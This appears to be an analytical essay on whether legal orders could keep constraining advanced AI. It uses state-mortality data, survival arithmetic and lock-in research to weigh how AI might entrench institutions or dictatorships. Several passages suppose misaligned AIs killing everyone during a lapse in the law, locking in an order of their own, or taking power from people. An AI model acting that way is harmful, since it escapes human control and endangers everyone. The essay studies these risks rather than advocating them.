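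States last longer than constitutions. An early study of 42 ancient empires found that an empire was as likely to end at the age of 20 as at 200. *The vulnerability of aging states* later applied survival analysis to two larger databases, of 324 and 291 premodern states, and found that a state's risk of ending rises for about the first two centuries and then levels off. According to the University of Exeter, a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives far beyond 100, while a few states have lasted for millennia.

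Some of these endings were not collapses. The database counts Rome's change from republic to empire, as well as coups that only replaced one Chinese dynasty with another (Kemp, 2024, *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*). The risk still rises with age when dynasties are left out, according to Bangladesh Post's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). Modern states may follow other patterns. *Cliophysics*, a study of African countries, found that the risk of political breakdown in many of them starts high, falls, then rises again, while others differ.

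### What outlasts them

Laws can outlast the constitutions they were made under. Napoleon's government enacted the French Civil Code in 1804, and it is still in force after about ten changes of constitution and a German occupation. Parliament has rewritten much of it, but the definition of property has not changed. A family could have handed down a vineyard under that definition for more than two hundred years, despite the changes of government.

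Rules against murder and theft are far older. A law code from the Sumerian city of Ur, written around 2100 BC, prescribes death for murder. The dynasty that issued it fell about a century later, but Aeon's *The great myth of empire collapse* reports that life in Ur seems to have gone on as normal, and that the average person might not have noticed the fall.

The assumption that laws and norms will keep constraining advanced AI requires private law and basic norms to last, and someone to enforce them on the strongest AIs. It doesn't require any particular constitution or state to last, so the short lives of constitutions are weaker evidence against it than they seem.

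The long survival of many norms makes legal orders seem more likely to last than they are. Each new government, however much it hated the old regime, had good reasons to keep most of the old rules, because its members wanted to keep their own houses and not be murdered, and because it needed the work of the people it ruled. In four thousand years, power has never passed to rulers who had neither of these reasons.

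Norms have also lapsed and come back. The survivors of a sacked city could rebuild it under the old laws, but that didn't help the people who had been killed. A five-year lapse would be barely noticeable in a history of property law, but it could be long enough for AIs to kill everyone, leaving nobody to restore the law.

### Why a small risk is not small enough

Suppose the chance of a breakdown from which people never recover is 1% a year. The chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37%. Over a thousand years, it falls to about one in 23,000. Cutting the annual risk to 0.1% would only make the same decline take about ten times as long.

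| Yearly risk of breakdown | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| Always 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 1%, halving every century | 37% | 13% | 13% |
| 1%, halving every decade | 82% | 82% | 82% |

In the last row, the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every ten years. The yearly risks add up to 10% for the first decade, 5% for the second and 2.5% for the third, and the total never exceeds 20%, however many decades follow. The chance of lasting for ever is therefore about 82%, and almost all the risk falls in the first few decades.

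A legal order has some chance of lasting forever only if its yearly risks of ending add up to a finite total. A constant risk, however small, adds up to an infinite total, and a falling risk can too if it falls too slowly. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on societal collapse, describes an idea associated with the writer Nassim Taleb, that the longer a human institution has lasted, the longer it can be expected to continue. Suppose that a law's remaining life is, on average, equal to its current age, so that a thousand-year-old law lasts another thousand years on average. In the simplest model that fits this, the yearly risk at a thousand years is 0.2%, and it halves each time the law's age doubles. A thousand-year-old law then has a 25% chance of reaching two thousand years, a 1% chance of reaching ten thousand, and no chance of lasting forever.

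The historical data give little reason to expect any legal order to last indefinitely. A premodern state's risk of ending rose as it aged and then stayed roughly constant, so all of these states were going to end eventually.

Nobody knows the yearly risk that a legal order that includes advanced AI will collapse. Someone who thought the risk was equally likely to stay at 1% a year or to start at 1% and halve every decade should put the chance that the order lasts a thousand years at 41%, virtually all of it from the second possibility. So for anyone who cares about the distant future, today's level of risk matters less than whether something will keep reducing it.

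### A century of change in ten years

If much of the risk to a legal order comes from shifts in power and wealth, that risk will build up faster when change speeds up.

Suppose that AI packs a century of ordinary change into each decade, and that each year's worth of change still carries a 1% risk of ending the legal order. The risk in each calendar year is then nearly 10%. At the old pace, the legal order would have a 61% chance of outlasting someone who lives another fifty years. At the new pace, that chance would fall below 1%, because she would live through five hundred years' worth of change.

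The effect on a falling risk depends on whether the repairs speed up too. If AI also helps courts and legislatures adapt ten times as fast, so that the risk halves with every ten years' worth of change, the chance of lasting forever is still 82%, and the dangerous period is shorter. But if hearings and elections continue at the human pace, and the risk halves only every calendar decade, ten times as much risk accumulates before each halving, and the chance of lasting forever falls to 13% (third row of the table).

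### How AI could make institutions last

Some researchers think advanced AI could itself make a legal order's risk of collapse fall over time. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions run by AI could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps much longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls that paper the best extended discussion of lock-in, which means fixing particular values or institutions in place for a very long time.

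Human institutions drift partly because the people who run them die, and their successors read the rules differently. An AI need not die, and its operators can copy it exactly and use error correction to protect the copies against damage. Suppose they keep three copies of a record, each with a 1% chance of corruption in any year, and once a year they repair any copy that differs from the other two. The record is lost only if at least two copies are corrupted in the same year, and the chance of that is about 0.03%. With eleven copies, at least six would have to be corrupted in the same year, and the chance falls to about one in two billion. If an institution kept adding copies as it grew, its yearly risks of losing the record would add up to a finite total, even over unlimited time.

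This works only if the copies fail independently. If every copy contains the same mistake, error correction will preserve the mistake perfectly.

People can disagree about what a legal text means even if it is perfectly preserved. An institution could keep a copy of the AI that its founders had trained and approved, run it centuries later, and ask it whether a new policy was what they had intended. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go*, the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to a United States that could ask the founders what they had meant by the constitution whenever it wanted, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. The institution could also replace a working AI with the stored copy if the working AI's values seemed to be drifting.

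Enforcement would be more reliable too. AI police wouldn't get tired or need a salary, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a regime would find it much easier to ensure permanent loyalty from AI supporters than from human ones.

#### What lock-in requires

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is feasible, without claiming that it is likely. It is demanding because someone must know how to give an AI the intended goals and check that it has them. This would be easiest if an AI's goals were stored in a separate file that engineers could copy and protect. Today's neural networks have no such file, so an institution upgrading its AIs would have to check each new version's goals against the old version's.

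This condition makes the persistence assumption much less appealing as a substitute for alignment, because an AI that faithfully enforces the law for a million years must at least be aligned with the law. Researchers who doubt that anyone will be able to align a superintelligence should also doubt that people could lock in a legal order that protects them, though they can still believe that misaligned AIs could lock in a legal order of their own.

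The institution must also be stronger than anyone who might want to overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues imagine most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set it up and giving it the means to defend itself. Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that a single power with stable values would take over everywhere. Even if one did dominate Earth's civilisation, he expects it to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue here". This is a fair objection to the word "indefinitely", but a billion years of legal protection would satisfy nearly everyone.

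A more serious worry is that the institution would decay from within. Hanson has suggested elsewhere that a world government might rot, as large software systems do when years of patches make them harder to change. Companies rot too, but competitors replace them, and a world government would have no competitors. Restoring a stored copy of the AI would undo some of the decay. But the copy would lack information about events after it was stored, and once updated, it might drift in the same direction for the same reasons.

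An institution could try to prevent drift by forbidding any line of thought that might change its values, which in the extreme case would mean ending philosophy. It is unclear whether it could do this and still cope with new technology, which may raise philosophical questions that an AI has to answer, such as whether a copied mind can own the original's house.

Later work treats lock-in as a real possibility. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill lists AI-enforced institutions among the developments that could have very lasting effects, along with a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. He is not confident that such events will happen. His personal estimate is that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely good and bad outcomes could still differ, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most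 of that reduction to come from things other than human extinction or AI taking power from people.

### Who the lasting order would protect

Error correction would preserve a dictator's decrees as well as it would a bill of rights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the automated armies and bureaucracies that free leaders from needing many supporters would also help them keep their values in place. In the past, people living under a bad regime could at least expect it to end. A steady 1% yearly risk of a legal order ending would be some comfort to people who dislike that order, though it is a poor prospect for those who want to keep it.

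Even a well-meant law can be bad to keep forever. Under the Civil Code of 1804, married women in France could not make most contracts without their husbands' permission, and they remained legally incapable until 1938. If Napoleon had had incorruptible AI judges to apply the code as he understood it, those restrictions might still be in force. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) warns that any set of values people write down is incomplete, and that values built into governing AI systems in 2026 could outlast the moral views that produced them, leaving people no way to contest them.

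The two dangers have opposite remedies. People who fear losing their protection will want rules that nobody can change, while people who fear that the rules are wrong or leave someone out will want to be able to change them. One compromise is to make a few protections permanent and leave the rest open to amendment. Germany's 1949 constitution does this on paper by forbidding any amendment that would affect its commitment to human dignity.

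An AI version could be much harder to evade, so its drafters would have to be more careful about whom it covered. If they limited it to biological humans, it might not protect someone who had moved her mind into a computer. If they covered every being with a mind, a trillion AIs might each be entitled to the same minimum of land and energy as a person, and there might not be enough for everyone.
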